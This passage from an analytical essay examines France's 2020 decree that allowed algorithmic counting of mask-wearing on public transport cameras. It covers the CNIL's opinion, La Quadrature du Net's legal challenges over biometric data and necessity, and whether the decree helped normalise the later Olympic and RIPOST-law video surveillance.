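The CNIL accepted the plan in its opinion of 17 December 2020, but made some requests. The transport ministry had assured it that operators would not use the counts to fine anyone or to send enforcement officers straight to a platform. They would play standard announcements where too few people wore masks, and might redeploy information staff. The CNIL found this purpose specific, explicit and legitimate, as the GDPR requires. It also agreed that public health could justify removing the right to object, though it called this fairly unusual. Derriennic's *Newsletter RGPD numéro 31* (2021), from a Paris law firm, stresses that the CNIL treated the fight against Covid-19 as an objective of constitutional value, which could justify temporary intrusions on privacy.

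The decree allowed the announcements, which helps explain why an operator might have wanted it even though the statistical exemption already existed. Under the CNIL's later guidance, a count that triggers an immediate response is not a statistic, and an announcement played when many passengers on a platform are unmasked looks very much like an immediate response.

The draft decree referred to using security cameras for statistical assessment without mentioning that an algorithm would do the counting, and the CNIL preferred to have this stated. It also wanted operators to tell passengers that they could not object. Genzwurker-Kastner reports that the final decree met both requests.

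The CNIL's opinion also warned of a "real risk" that the cameras would spread a feeling of being watched, get people used to intrusive technologies and make these seem ordinary, and lead to more surveillance. The CNIL had used almost the same words in its notice of June 2020. It considered the one-year limit necessary for this kind of system, and recommended regular assessments of whether the cameras were helping the wider health strategy, with the results sent to the CNIL.

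None of this was a rejection, but press readers could easily have thought it was. The news site Eunews, for example, quoted the June criticism at length in its report on the decree and did not mention the December opinion.

### Did any operator use the decree?

It is unclear whether any transport operator used the permission the decree gave. L'Indipendente's *In Francia un sistema di videosorveglianza controllerà l'utilizzo della mascherina* (2021) said cameras would monitor buses, metros and trains, but the decree only allowed this. Eunews reported that Datakalab would make its technology available to the government, but that does not mean an operator had signed a contract. The minister responsible for transport, Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, announced on Twitter that "smart cameras" could now be used on public transport, then deleted the tweet after an outcry, which is unlikely to have encouraged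 any operator to go first.

The RATP was an obvious candidate to use the decree because it had already run a trial. It wrote to the CNIL about smart cameras on 10 March 2022, shortly before the decree was due to expire. The letter described several counting projects, including ones on bus passengers' journeys, crowded platforms and crowding inside trains, but none that counted masks. This suggests, though only weakly, that the decree had little practical effect.

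### Eleven purposes and a hand count

La Quadrature du Net criticised the decree within days. On Twitter it complained of a "manifest absence of necessity", and on 15 March it published a post calling the decree illegal. *The French Government Permits Automated Video Surveillance of Mask Wearing* summarises that post.

It argued first that the internal security code lists eleven purposes for public cameras, and that producing statistics is not one of them. Parliament wrote that list, so a decree should not be able to lengthen it. Ramel and Conerardy, writing in the same month, suggested that mask counting came close to one of the eleven, regulating transport flows. That argument is weak, because a mask does not change how passengers move through a station. A better defence is that the cameras were already filming for security, and the count was only a further use of the same images. The GDPR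 generally treats statistics as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data. The CNIL did not discuss the eleven purposes in its opinion, and the question does not seem to have reached a court.

The association also argued that staff posted around the network could count masks by hand. The arithmetic is on its side. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

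1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

people. If roughly 90% of passengers wear masks and the operator wants to be within two percentage points, that comes to 865 passengers. An employee who checks one passenger every four seconds would finish in under an hour. Real passengers are not a random sample, and the people on a platform at 8 a.m. may behave differently from those at midnight, so the operator would need several sessions. It would still be a small job.

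Targeted announcements would have required a new figure for every station every 20 minutes, which hand counts could not have provided. But an operator can play an announcement in every station with almost no effort and without measuring anything.

The CNIL did not consider hand counts in its opinion, which is a gap. It was stricter with the town of Valenciennes. La Quadrature du Net's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) quotes a warning in which the CNIL told the town to document that no less intrusive alternative to its video software existed.

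Privacy International's *France to use CCTV to monitor mask-wearing on public transport* records another complaint, that the government had avoided parliamentary and public scrutiny by acting by decree. The CNIL thought a decree was legally sufficient in this case, but it too was asking Parliament for a general law on new surveillance tools.

### Is a counted face biometric data?

In March 2022, La Quadrature du Net went further and told the CNIL that all algorithmic video surveillance of people processes biometric data, even when the software only counts them. This matters because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people uniquely, apart from a short list of exceptions.

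La Quadrature du Net argued that video software meets every part of the GDPR's definition of biometric data. It said that running an algorithm on the footage is specific technical processing, and that behavioural characteristics include an accessory someone is wearing at a given moment, which would cover a mask. It also argued that unique identification requires only singling one person out from a group, not knowing their name, and that software that counts the people who do something has to "recognise" each of them. The association relied on the EDPB's guidelines, which class a system as biometric if it uses physical features to detect and follow specific people, such as visitors to a shopping centre.

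The CNIL had taken the opposite view of mask counters in December 2020. It said they were not meant to identify anyone and technically could not, so they had no reason to process biometric data. In the April 2021 interview *Vidéo intelligente dans les trains, bus et métros*, Winston Maxwell, director of studies in digital law at the engineering school Télécom Paris, compared the task to telling a cat from a dog in a picture.

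The association is right that a program that counts people rather than detections has to link each face from one image to the next, as the Cannes example showed. But it can do this by position alone, without comparing facial features, because a face that appears a few pixels from where one was a tenth of a second earlier is almost certainly the same face. The EDPB was concerned with systems that detect a person again when they come back or enter another area. Those systems need a lasting description of the person, which a mask counter doesn't keep if it discards each face as it leaves the picture.

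La Quadrature du Net's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), a dossier for members of parliament, describes amendments proposed in the European debate on regulating artificial intelligence. They would create a category of "biometrics-based data" for bodily data that do not identify anyone uniquely. The association presents this as a way to end a sterile argument, but the proposal also suggests that the GDPR's definition does not already cover such data, since there would otherwise be little need for a new category. The CNIL has the better case on mask counts, though the association's reading is much stronger for software that follows a suspect from camera to camera.

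### The normalisation argument

Even a lawful mask counter could do harm if it prepared the way for something worse. The argument that it did has three premises:

1. A crisis supplies a use of the technology that most people accept.
2. This use makes the technology credible and familiar.
3. Lawmakers then extend the technology to uses that people would not have accepted at the outset.

La Quadrature du Net does not seem to have made this argument about Datakalab in 2020. Its March 2022 paper mentions software that detects missing masks, with a footnote to an article on Datakalab and the RATP. But that passage makes a different point, that companies were adding to the behaviour cameras look for, such as fly-tipping and standing still, without any democratic decision.

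The 2023 dossier comes closer to a general theory. It cites the researcher Jules Boykoff, who builds on Naomi Klein's "shock doctrine", the idea that governments use disasters to push through policies. In Boykoff's version, governments use celebrations such as the Olympics in the same way. Covid-19 would fit Klein's version well, but the association applied the theory to the Games. The association linked the mask cameras to normalisation late and mostly by implication.

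In *En France, la surveillance rogne sur les libertés publiques*, the journalists Pouré and Le Foll (2021) had already argued that such deployments gave credibility to technologies that were still marginal, including smart video surveillance. They name Datakalab among the companies that adapted their technology to the pandemic, but their best example is Two-I, which rebranded its city management software for Covid-19 during the first lockdown. The software showed alerts for "absence of mask" and "fever" on a city map, alongside car accidents and traffic jams, and an operator could click on an alert to watch the live video. Two-I had added mask detection to a general surveillance product, whereas Datakalab's counter, which produced a percentage, was a much more limited tool.

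The CNIL and Maxwell warned of different mechanisms. The CNIL worried that people who see cameras like these every day would stop minding them. Maxwell described a "ratchet effect" in the law. Each new system can probably pass the proportionality test on its own, because it has a legitimate aim and a clear legal basis, but the combined effect of all of them is still poorly understood. La Quadrature du Net alleges intent, and in 2024 it called the Olympic experiment a "hypocritical maneuver" to legalise police technology through small steps. Maxwell's argument is the easiest to defend, because it requires neither a plan nor a change in public opinion.

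### From the Olympics to the RIPOST law

The third premise has the most evidence behind it. In January 2023, Parliament was about to examine a bill for the 2024 Paris Olympics that included an "experiment" with algorithmic video surveillance. In its dossier, La Quadrature du Net predicted that the state would not give up the technology after 2025. It pointed to earlier temporary measures that had become permanent, such as powers from the state of emergency and the "black boxes" that the intelligence services use to analyse communications data.

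Parliament passed the law, and the prediction has so far proved correct. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that the state renewed the experiment until 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics, and that Article 50 of the RIPOST law, a broad security law from summer 2026, extends it until 2030. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws, approved nearly all of the RIPOST law.

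The association says the new law also widens the experiment considerably. Until now, the authorities could use the software only for events such as football matches, concerts and festivals, and for a few weeks at most. They will also be able to use it around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Each authorisation can last three months and be renewed without limit while the threat persists. A ministerial order will list the buildings.

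The trial's extension is hard to attribute to good results, because the committee that evaluated the Olympic experiment had doubts about the software's effectiveness. If the normalisation argument is right, one would expect a trial to be extended despite such criticism. But during the passage of the RIPOST law, a joint committee of the two chambers of Parliament dropped an amendment that would have legalised similar software in supermarkets.

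### Did the mask cameras contribute?

Like the mask decree, the 2023 bill was temporary and let software analyse images from existing cameras. It also stated that the software would process no biometric data, much as the CNIL had said of mask counters. The government may have used the decree as a model, but its lawyers would probably have chosen these safeguards anyway, because the safeguards addressed objections that the CNIL had been raising for years.

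Cannes went on to try new software at its 2024 film festival, and the RATP planned further tests around Taylor Swift's concerts that year. The suppliers were different, however. The association names Wintics and Videtics among the companies that won the Olympic contracts.

The most direct link is Datakalab's submission to the prime minister's review, which used the company's mask counter to argue for changing the law. It shows that a supplier tried to use the pandemic deployment to get wider permission, but not that it persuaded anyone in government.

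Much of the record is evidence against the charge of normalisation. The RATP gave up its trial and the decree expired after a year, so this step towards normalisation was apparently reversed. When the association listed temporary measures that had become permanent, it left out the mask decree, which was less than two years old and would have been the closest precedent.

The Olympic software that the later laws authorise alerts an operator to an event, such as an abandoned bag, so that someone can decide whether to intervene. A mask counter reports only the percentage of people wearing masks, and nobody has to look at any particular passenger. The two may share code for detecting people, but the mask decree gave the police no legal basis for such alerts, and the government had to go to Parliament for one.

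There is also little sign that people grew used to the cameras. The RATP told the CNIL in 2022 that passengers had accepted its platform-crowding trial fairly well, but it gave no figures and had an obvious interest in saying so. Djebbari's deleted tweet suggests that mask cameras still embarrassed a minister almost a year after the trials began. No one appears to have surveyed passengers before and after the trials to see whether the cameras changed their minds.

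Demand for this technology predated the pandemic. Cannes had chosen tracking software in 2016, and Marseille had put out a tender for video analysis in 2018. La Quadrature du Net itself wrote in 2024 that the Olympic law served to legalise systems the police already used widely. If so, lawmakers were responding to existing products from Briefcam and its competitors, and would very likely have passed the same law without the mask detection cameras. Evidence to the contrary would have to come from the people who made the law, for instance a minister or rapporteur citing the mask decree as a precedent in the 2023 debates. The campaign does not seem to have produced any such evidence.
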